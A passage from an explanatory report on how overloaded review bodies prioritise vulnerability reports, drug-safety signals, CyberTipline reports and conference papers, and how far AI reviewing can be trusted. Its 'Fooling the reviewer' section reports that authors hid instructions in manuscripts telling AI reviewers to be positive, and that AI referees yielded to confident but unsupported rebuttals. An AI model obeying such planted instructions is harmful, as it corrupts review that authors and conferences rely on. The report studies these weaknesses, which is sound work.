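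The rule also ignores deadlines, because it treats an hour of review today as equal to an hour next month. Suppose two findings each take ten hours to review. One is worth 40 units and can wait, while the other is worth 30 units but only if the team reviews it today. Under the rule, the team reviews the first and loses the second, although it could have had both by reversing the order. When problems do continuous damage, it is better to rank findings by the harm each week of delay would cause, divided by the hours needed to review them.

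Attackers exploit some flaws before reviewers can start ranking them. In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, Garrity (2026) found that 23.43% of the flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited in the first half of the year showed signs of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. Ranking published flaws can limit the damage from those attacks but can't prevent the first ones.

### Findings that never reach the front

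Now suppose 1,240 new findings arrive every week in the same mix. Reviewing group B takes all 100 of the team's hours each week, so nobody opens a finding from A or C. After a year, the unread findings from A alone would include about 208 real problems.

A review body can prevent this by raising each finding's priority as it waits. Computer operating systems use the same technique, called aging, to make sure every program eventually gets a turn. If each finding gains half a point a week, a finding from A, which starts at 2, matches a new one from B after four weeks, and a finding from C does so after just over seven.

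Promoting old findings works well for a team that can keep up on average but has bad weeks, but poorly for one that is permanently overloaded. In the example, 550 hours of work arrive every week and the team has 100 hours for review, so old findings would keep reaching the front of the queue. After about three months, the team would be reviewing all three groups in the proportions in which they arrive, and would avert about 164 units a week, the same as if it had never ranked the findings.

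Reserved quotas are safer for an overloaded team. Suppose it keeps 80 hours for the top of the ranking and sets aside ten hours each for A and C. It then reviews 160 findings from B, two from A and 40 from C, and averts 344 units instead of 400. The quotas reduce the benefit by 14%, however long the backlog becomes. If the team picks the reserved findings at random, it can also use them to check whether the estimated probabilities are right.

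Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk‐based regulation aims low*, observe that regulators tend to concentrate on high risks at first, although low-risk companies and activities usually make up most of what they oversee. Some laws guarantee those companies a minimum of attention by requiring inspections at fixed intervals. In their 2010 article, Black and Baldwin treat such laws as an obstacle to risk-based regulation. They are one, but they also work as a crude quota for low-priority cases.

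Performance targets can distort priorities more seriously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive could adopt a more risk-based approach only after its sponsoring department stopped using the number of inspections as a key measure of its performance. If a ministry judged the team in the example by the number of findings it closed, the team would score best by spending all 100 hours on group C. It would close 400 findings and avert 40 units of harm.

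### Who chooses the cutoff?

The formula ranks findings but doesn't determine how many to review. In the example, the team stops after group B because it has run out of hours. Another 200 hours would cover group A and avert 400 more units. After that, 250 hours on group C would avert only 100. Whether either is worth paying for depends on staff costs and how much harm the public will accept.

Black and Baldwin argue that every risk-based system requires this decision, and that politics often settles it. A regulator that publishes its priorities admits that it will pay little attention to some dangers, while politicians and the public expect it to protect everyone. The regulator is most exposed when something goes wrong in an area it had rated as low risk. In a crisis, it may lose the freedom to decide how much risk to tolerate.

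The British financial regulator had a risk-based system before the banking crisis of 2007–09, while the government was praising "light touch" regulation. The regulator's chairman and the governor of the Bank of England later told a parliamentary committee that they would have met political hostility if they had tried to restrain the banks. Politicians had therefore helped to set how much risk the regulator tolerated, regardless of the scores its system produced.

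Political and professional assumptions also affect which risks get a score. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, say that choosing which risks to address involves "inescapably normative and political choices". Before the financial crisis, most regulators believed it was enough to check each bank's stability. They didn't recognise the danger from the connections between banks, so even a careful ranking could not have put it near the top.

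Regulators still have good reason to set explicit cutoffs. As Black and Baldwin point out, they have always had more rules than they could enforce, so they have had to choose. A written system makes those choices visible. In CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, says that clear criteria and timelines improve transparency, predictability and resource planning. CISA officials also cite a Verizon report that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Many teams were already leaving dangerous flaws unfixed without having deliberately chosen which ones to leave.

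An explicit cutoff gives reviewers permission to postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA hopes that the time saved on the 60% can be used to fix the 1% faster. Beardsley, who now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

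Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make its matching rules mandatory the same day. If agencies miss the deadlines, the written criteria should at least show which kinds of flaw they are failing to fix in time. Congress could then decide whether to pay for more staff or accept a longer wait.

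## What gets missed under risk-based prioritization?

A serious finding can rank so low that nobody reads it, or a reviewer can read it and wrongly dismiss it. More staff would reduce the number of unread findings, but a reviewer who no longer expects to find a problem can miss one even with plenty of time.

### Why serious findings end up at the bottom

Ranking models learn from past problems, so they tend to give low scores to harms that don't resemble those problems. The European Medicines Agency's statistical screen, for instance, missed or was late to flag 188 of 405 important drug reactions. A new kind of harm may also lack a settled name. If five doctors see the same unfamiliar syndrome, one may report it as a rash and the others as a fever, joint pain, fatigue and a blood disorder. Each pairing of the drug with a reaction then has only one report, and a signal requires three.

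Products with few users have a similar disadvantage. Suppose two drugs each cause liver failure in one patient in 1,000, and doctors report one case in ten. A drug with 100,000 users will produce about 100 cases and ten reports. A drug for a rare disease, with 2,000 users, will produce about two cases and probably no reports. Its patients run the same risk, but the drug would need about 30,000 users before the agency could expect three reports.

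Flaws that are minor on their own can also become serious in combination. CISA's new decision tree allows 60 days to fix a flaw that outsiders can reach if they can't automate the attack or gain total control. A flaw on an internal server can wait for the next major upgrade if attackers can't automate its use, even if it would give them total control of that server. An attacker who gets into the network through the first flaw can then use the second to take over the server. Both deadlines are reasonable, but each is set without considering the other flaw.

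Reviewers can't check every combination of flaws. An agency with 1,000 low-priority flaws has 499,500 possible pairs, and some attacks use three or more. The agency can narrow the search to flaws on systems that connect to each other, but it then needs an accurate map of its network.

### When a ranking supplies its own evidence

Reviewers' verdicts often become the data for the next ranking. A finding that nobody reads gets no verdict, so an early mistake in the ranking can last for years.

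Suppose a company receives 500 findings a month about each of two products, X and Y, and its team can read only 500 of these 1,000 a month. 2% of the findings about X are actually serious, compared with 4% of those about Y. The team reads 100 of each as a trial and happens to find three serious ones for X and only one for Y. When 4% of findings are serious, a sample of 100 has about a 9% chance of containing at most one serious finding. X looks worse, so the team spends the next year reading only findings about X.

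| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate after the trial | 3% | 1% |
| Findings received over the next year | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Findings read | 6,000 | 0 |
| Serious findings received | 120 | 240 |
| Serious findings discovered | 120 | 0 |
| Estimated rate after the year | 2% | 1% |

The team's estimate for X is now almost exactly right. Its estimate for Y is still based on 100 findings from a year ago, and more work on X won't correct it. The team would have found twice as many serious problems by reading findings about Y instead.

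The result is worse if the software counts unread findings as harmless. The records then show 123 serious findings out of 6,100 for X and one out of 6,100 for Y, so Y appears to be 123 times safer than X even though it is twice as dangerous.

Reading just 50 findings a month about Y would fix this. On average, the estimate for Y would overtake the estimate for X in the second month.

Few real rankings exclude a whole product, but milder versions of the problem are hard to avoid. EPSS is trained on attacks that sensors have detected, and many sensors recognise an attack only if somebody has written a rule for it. Flaws that nobody thought worth writing a rule for will therefore look safer than they are.

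### Exploited flaws without an analysis

The NVD's collapse in 2024 shows how many dangerous flaws can sit in a backlog. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted the new flaws that NVD analysts had not yet processed and checked how many of them attackers were already using. The May figures come from Garrity's *The Real Danger Lurking in the NVD Backlog* (2024), and the September figures come from a follow-up, *Danger is Still Lurking in the NVD Backlog* (2024).

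| New flaws since 12 February 2024 | By May | By September |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 12,720 | 25,357 |
| Not analysed | 11,885 (93%) | 18,358 (72%) |
| Known exploited flaws | 59 | 197 |
| Exploited and not analysed | 30 (51%) | 92 (47%) |

The analysts favoured exploited flaws. By May they had processed about half of them, compared with 6% of the rest. But the number of unanalysed exploited flaws still tripled over the summer.

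Garrity's counts use VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, which includes every flaw in CISA's KEV catalog and many more. In May 2024 VulnCheck was tracking twice as many exploited flaws as CISA, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The counts are therefore compatible with NIST's statement in April 2026 that its backlog contained no KEV flaws. NIST could have analysed every flaw in CISA's catalog and still left dozens of others on VulnCheck's list waiting.

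The NVD had not analysed every known exploited flaw, though. The security company Socket quotes an update that the NVD issued once its new team of analysts was complete, which said the team had dealt with all the known exploited flaws "that were in the backlog", so some must have been waiting there. NIST's later statement can still be true of April 2026. Giving a flaw priority doesn't guarantee prompt analysis when hardly any analysts are working.

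Garrity's counts don't show that the missing analyses led to any break-ins. By September, 86% of the new flaws had a severity score from CISA or another source, so users still had some guidance. VulnCheck also stands to gain customers when people lose faith in the NVD.

A more lasting weakness is that a flaw enters the KEV catalog only after attackers have used it. NIST's other two criteria, federal use and critical software, can give a flaw priority before any attack. But a flaw in a program that only schools use may not get priority until after its first known attack. NIST argues that flaws outside its criteria can badly affect the systems that have them but generally pose less systemic risk. That is a defensible way to allocate limited hours, though the schools still bear the risk.

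### The CyberTipline

American technology companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of on their services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, receives the reports through its CyberTipline, adds what information it can, and passes them to police in the US and abroad. In the US, most reports go to regional task forces, which can investigate a report, hand it to local police or close it. The task forces don't have time to investigate every report, according to Lawfare.

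NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 99% of them from companies, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

Much of the first sorting is automatic. Once NCMEC's analysts have labelled an image or video, its systems store a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and recognise the file if it arrives again. This saves a great deal of work, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. It also lets staff concentrate on new material, which may show a child who is still being abused.

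An old image can still lead to a child in danger if the person who shared it is abusing someone. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, based on interviews with 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society, describes how an officer may have two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single file, and no way to tell from them which to investigate first. One investigation leads nowhere, and the other uncovers continuing abuse.

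No ranking model can separate two reports that contain the same information. To tell them apart, the police need more details from the company, such as the time of the upload, the internet address it came from and any chat messages, but many companies leave these fields empty. The Stanford researchers found that gaps in staff knowledge were worst at platforms that make few reports, so a child whose abuser uses one of these platforms may be harder to find.

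The law makes it harder to improve the reports. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC is a government body or agent. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, the companies could become government agents too, and courts might throw out evidence they found without a warrant. Another appeals court ruled in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already viewed it. Automated matching makes reports easier to send, but companies that use it often haven't viewed the files, so the reports can take longer to check.

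Delays also led to lost evidence. At the time of the Stanford study, companies had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police followed up. Congress has since extended the period to a year.

AI-related reports to the U.S. CyberTipline rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but the last figure is misleading. More than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had gathered to train AI models. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* cites an Amazon spokesperson who said none of it was AI-generated. Without Amazon's reports, the total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure. Over 182,000 of these involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More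 Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that the figures count reports, not victims.

Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material in AI training data may well have been accurate, but they contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. An NCMEC official called them "inactionable" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon replied that it doesn't have the details an investigator would need because of how it sources the data. NCMEC says the company's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

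Some of the other growth came from a change in the law. Since 2024, companies have also had to report online enticement, in which someone contacts a child to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. These reports rose 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million. In just over 800 of them, or about one in 1,700, an offender had travelled to meet a child. An officer could read enticement reports for weeks without seeing such a case, and people are more likely to miss things they almost never see.

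### Rare problems in plain sight

Psychologists have measured this with simple search tasks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of them could press a key to change their previous answer.

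| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The results closely matched Wolfe's without the extra key, but with it, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. People had often seen the tool, but they were so used to pressing the key for "absent" that they pressed it again. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity itself may not cause many misses. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the miss rate of people who could correct themselves was still more than twice as high when tools were rare.

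Careless key presses are also unlikely to explain why professionals who take their time miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the scans over nine months to keep cancers rare, at about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, with cancer in half the scans, they missed only 12%.

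The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, all six radiologists found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

This is the best field evidence, but the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers wouldn't lead to a biopsy for any patient, which may have made them more willing to call a scan suspicious. Their false alarm rate was higher there, 27% against 20%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wolfe also stresses in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the 30% isn't the hospital's usual miss rate, because the team chose the cases for the experiment.

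An earlier laboratory study of radiologists found that the rarity of disease had no significant effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues explain that the study measured how well readers could tell diseased scans from healthy ones. That ability can stay the same while readers become less willing to call a doubtful scan diseased, which leads them to miss more cancers.

How often reviewers catch a problem depends on how rare its type is, as well as how rare problems are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a phone game about searching luggage, found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may have cared less than real screeners would, since nobody's safety depends on a phone game. Still, the pattern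 suggests that new kinds of harm may rank low and then get past even the reviewers who read those findings.

All these experiments used images that people examined for seconds or minutes. A maintainer may spend hours on a bug report and run the code, so the miss rates don't apply to software flaws or side-effect reports. They are more relevant to triage, where staff make quick decisions about many items, few of which turn out to matter. In 2025 fewer than 5% of the reports curl received were real, which is well within the range where participants began to miss things.

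### Too many warnings

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many, especially when most of them turn out not to matter. Some of the best field evidence comes from medical software that reminds doctors about tests and treatments. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that 112 primary-care clinicians in the US became about 30% less likely to accept any one reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

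Ancker's team observed ordinary practice and didn't assign reminders at random. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and doctors may have good reasons to reject some reminders. Still, the study suggests that false alarms and duplicates not only take up reviewers' time but can also make them less attentive to the real problems that follow.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed, according to the review in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

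Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff blame hasty responses, which would be a reason to make it easy for reviewers to reopen a decision. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame lapses of attention in their 60 participants, which would be a better reason for shorter shifts.

Planting known targets among the real ones has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the images. When the researchers added images that contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the original Ts without raising more false alarms. Airports in many countries already do something similar by projecting fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

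The benefit of planting targets depended on the targets resembling the real ones, so planting old problems will do little to help reviewers notice a new kind. Planting may also do no better than adding a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no gain in sensitivity over double screening.

A review body could plant old, confirmed cases in its triage queue, which would also measure how many its staff miss. This would suit an agency with paid assessors better than an open-source project, where volunteers would probably resent spending their free time on a test.

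### What an audit sample can prove

Reviewers can estimate how many serious problems triage has missed by fully assessing an audit sample, which is a random selection of low-priority or dismissed findings. The selection has to be random because reviewers who pick the findings that look most interesting repeat the judgment they are supposed to be testing.

Suppose a body has 100,000 unread findings, audits some of them and finds nothing serious. If a share *p* of the pile is serious, the chance that *n* random findings include no serious ones is:

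chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)^*n*

To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, the audit must be large enough that, if a share *p* of the unread findings were serious, the chance of finding none would be at most 5%. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* findings, a result known as the rule of three. To conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unread findings are serious, reviewers must therefore read about 3,000 of them and find no serious cases.

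| Findings audited, none serious | Highest plausible rate | Serious findings that could remain in 100,000 | Chance of the same clean result if 100 are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 5% |

Even if the pile contains 100 serious problems, the body should expect an audit of 100 findings to come back clean nine times out of ten. A clean audit can't even rule out 3,000 serious problems. A manager who reports only that "the audit found nothing serious" is saying something true but giving a false impression, so an audit report should always include the highest plausible rate of serious problems.

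Even if reviewers find nothing serious in 3,000 reviews, up to 100 serious findings could remain. If they find one serious case, the highest plausible rate of serious findings rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every serious case they read. People tend to miss serious cases when they are rare, and they are rarer in the low-priority pile than elsewhere. If auditors overlooked 30%, as the radiologists in the clinic did, they would need about 4,300 clean reviews instead of 3,000. An audit that examines findings one at a time would also miss minor flaws that are dangerous only in combination.

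At half an hour each, 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. The NVD's analysts would need almost a month to do them at their 2025 pace. An overloaded body can spread the reviews over a year and combine the results, as long as the mix of findings and the triage rules stay much the same.

### Auditing where misses are likely

Stratified sampling lets reviewers learn more from the same hours of work. They divide the findings into groups and draw a separate random sample from each, taking more from groups where they suspect triage performs poorly.

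Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 unread findings concern products with few users, and 2% of those, or 100, are serious. The other 95,000 contain no serious findings. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 from the small group, with a 36% chance that none of them is serious. If reviewers instead took 300 from the small group and 700 from the rest, they could expect to find six serious ones, with about a 0.2% chance of finding none. They would know a little less about the large group, where the highest plausible rate of serious findings would be 0.43% instead of 0.32%.

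Reviewers have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose they review 1,000 findings from a pile of 100,000 and identify six serious cases, all among 300 findings from a group of 5,000 that they deliberately oversampled. Six in 300 is 2%, and 2% of 5,000 gives an estimate of 100 serious cases in the whole pile. Without weighting, the estimate would be 600.

Stratified sampling relies on somebody guessing where the misses are, so every group needs some reviews, including the groups nobody worries about. Reviewers can then add their verdicts to the data for the next ranking, which helps correct mistakes like the one about product Y.

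Appeals can help identify findings that were wrongly set aside. The person who submitted a finding often knows more about it than the staff who set it aside, and can point out what they overlooked. An appeal also directs reviewers to one finding, while auditors have to search through thousands. If appeals about one product succeed unusually often, reviewers should sample more of that product's findings.

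The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how much triage misses, because people can appeal only if they know about a decision and have the time to contest it. A child whose abuser appears in an unread CyberTipline report usually doesn't know the report exists.

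## How much of the reviewing can AI do?

Audits, appeals and second readings take staff time, so overloaded review bodies have good reason to hand some of their work to AI. They could use it to remove duplicates, rank findings, assess them or make the final decision. They need separate evidence that AI is reliable at each task, because some mistakes do more damage than others and some are much easier to catch.

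### Duplicates and rankings

Removing duplicates could save a lot of work, since more than a fifth of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws were duplicates. Before trusting a program to do this, a review body should test it on pairs of reports that staff have already compared. It should count wrong merges separately from missed duplicates, because a wrong merge can hide a real problem, while a missed duplicate mostly wastes time. Drug-safety staff have used a matching program since 2014, but long use can't replace such a test, because few people notice when a report is wrongly merged with another. Linking suspected duplicates instead of deleting them limits the harm from wrong merges, since a reviewer can separate them again.

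Ranking needs a stricter test, because people may never read the findings at the bottom. A review body should test the model on findings that arrived after the model was built, measure what share of the important findings rank high enough for staff to read, and audit a random sample of the rest. Lareb's model probably missed about 18% of the drug reports that needed clinical review. Elastic's system agreed with the company's engineers on 85% of its verdicts on software flaws, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 15% were harmless false alarms or real flaws that the system dismissed.

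*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared how well scores from human and AI-written reviews predicted which papers the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2026. Among 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, a randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time with human reviews and about 71% with AI-written reviews. Area chairs knew which reviews looked fully AI-written and may have discounted them, which could explain part of the gap.

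### Twenty-three thousand AI reviews

To trust an AI's assessments, a review body needs to know how many real problems the AI finds, how many of its criticisms are wrong, and how people perform on the same items. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence provided some of this information in late 2025, when it ran the first conference-wide trial of AI reviews on live submissions.

Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review,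 criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, and OpenAI donated the computing.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. The last three rows of this table cover only reviewers and more senior committee members.

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
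|---|---|---|
| It was useful | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It raised concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in spotting technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. In written comments, respondents complained that the AI misread equations and tables, judged novelty and significance poorly, and wrote reviews so long that they made more work for everyone.

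The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors may also have rated the AI reviews more generously because the AI couldn't vote to reject their papers. The trial is better evidence that AI can produce useful comments than that it can reduce reviewers' workload, because reviewers still had all their usual work to do and another review to read.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having an AI model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those affecting a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, so the system sometimes found a problem and then left it out of the final review. These figures measure only recall, so a system that criticised everything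 would also score well. There is no figure for human reviewers on the same papers.

### Fooling the reviewer

Tests on ordinary papers can't show what will happen once authors start writing for AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, at about 25 cents each, without new experiments. The rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The gain is modest, but many ICLR papers score close to the acceptance threshold.

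The rewriting model was given an earlier AI review of each paper, so it could address the points raised there. Most of its changes were stylistic, though it also added some interpretations that the results didn't support. Clearer or more confident prose may sway human reviewers too. Baumann and colleagues respond that people's different weaknesses partly cancel out, while one trick can work on every paper that the same model reviews.

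In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI referees on real ICLR submissions and found other weaknesses. The referees favoured prestigious institutions, penalised cautious wording and gave way to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence. Some authors have already hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling any AI reviewer to be positive.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that conferences shouldn't use current AI to write reviews. They want organisers to first test whether any system resists manipulation, show that it raises few enough false alarms, and publish its instructions and model version. Some of their evidence against AI is weaker than it looks. AI scores correlated with human scores at only 0.15 in their simulations, but scores from two human reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlated at only about 0.20. The two figures may not be strictly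 comparable, but they suggest that human scores are an unreliable standard for judging AI.

It still makes sense to test first, and some conferences have acted on this. NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to randomly assign reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with a structured AI tool. Area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the AAAI survey. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, chose to show AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttal period, and to ask them how accurate the reviews were.

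### Accept or reject

An AI that makes final decisions would have to do more than match past ones, because past decisions include mistakes. But most tests measure how well an AI matches past decisions. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested a panel of AI reviewers with different instructions on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. Another AI combined their views into a verdict, which matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of the papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

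Rejecting every paper would have scored about 55%, so the panel had learned something about what ICLR accepts. The human reviewers had an advantage, since their recommendations helped determine the decisions. But a closer match to ICLR's decisions wouldn't necessarily mean better choices, since two human committees that judged the same papers for NeurIPS agreed on only 77% of them.

The instructions made a large difference. An AI reviewer told to be permissive matched only 46.8% of the decisions, fewer than it would have matched by rejecting every paper. Whoever writes the instructions therefore sets much of the standard for acceptance, even if no person reads the papers.

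Sahu and colleagues found the AI strong at checking facts and covering the literature but weak at judging new methods and theory, and recommended leaving complex judgments to experts. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area and program chairs, who broadly agreed. They accepted AI for tasks such as making a review clearer, but wanted people to remain responsible for judging novelty and deciding which papers to accept. Fourteen people are too few to represent a whole field, but their concern about responsibility would remain even if AI became more accurate, because authors, patients and software users need somebody who can explain a decision and correct it.

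### Invented references

In 2026, ICLR's organisers automated a narrower task, checking whether cited publications exist. Many submissions cited ones that didn't, a common error in AI-written text. The system extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web.

The system raised many false alarms. For example, it flagged references to real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. So area chairs checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission. ICLR desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

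This worked despite the false alarms because the question was narrow and a person could usually settle it with a short search. A false alarm meant a few minutes of checking, and no author lost a publication over it. The process shows less about what the system missed, since nobody had to check the references it passed. It also doesn't check whether a real reference supports the claim that cites it, or whether the research is any good.

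### Seventeen million lines in a day

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, someone could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would fail 23 times before reaching 89. Checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Finding a proof means choosing a route through an enormous number of possible steps, but a computer checking it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

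On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on powerful computers.

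The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Volunteers had established four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was right.
- The code compiled without errors.
- It proved that statement and not some other one.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

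They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers that year, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

The computers could not confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to read it. In this case that was fairly easy, because the statement is only a few lines long and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. It says that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of one half.

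Other statements are harder to get right. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero gives a counterexample to the formal version. People would notice this error when nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

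The formal statement may also cover only part of what a paper claims. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

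Reading a theorem's statement can be a large job in itself. In one AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. People also have to work out which ideas in a proof are new and what else they might be useful for, which can take far longer than a day.

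A software reproducer helps in the same way, but less, because it shows that a fault occurs but not that the fault matters, as curl's maintainers found. Reviewers have no comparable test to run on many other findings, such as side-effect reports and most scientific papers.

### Second opinions from similar models

When a finding has no easy check, a review body may ask a second AI to confirm it. This helps only if the second AI makes different mistakes from the first.

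Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better, on questions with a known answer. They then measured ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A standard formula converts *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The errors of ten AI judges, built from five openly available models, had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

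The leading models also erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose this ratio holds for two judges that are each right 92% of the time. The second would then repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent, so it would catch fewer than half of those mistakes.

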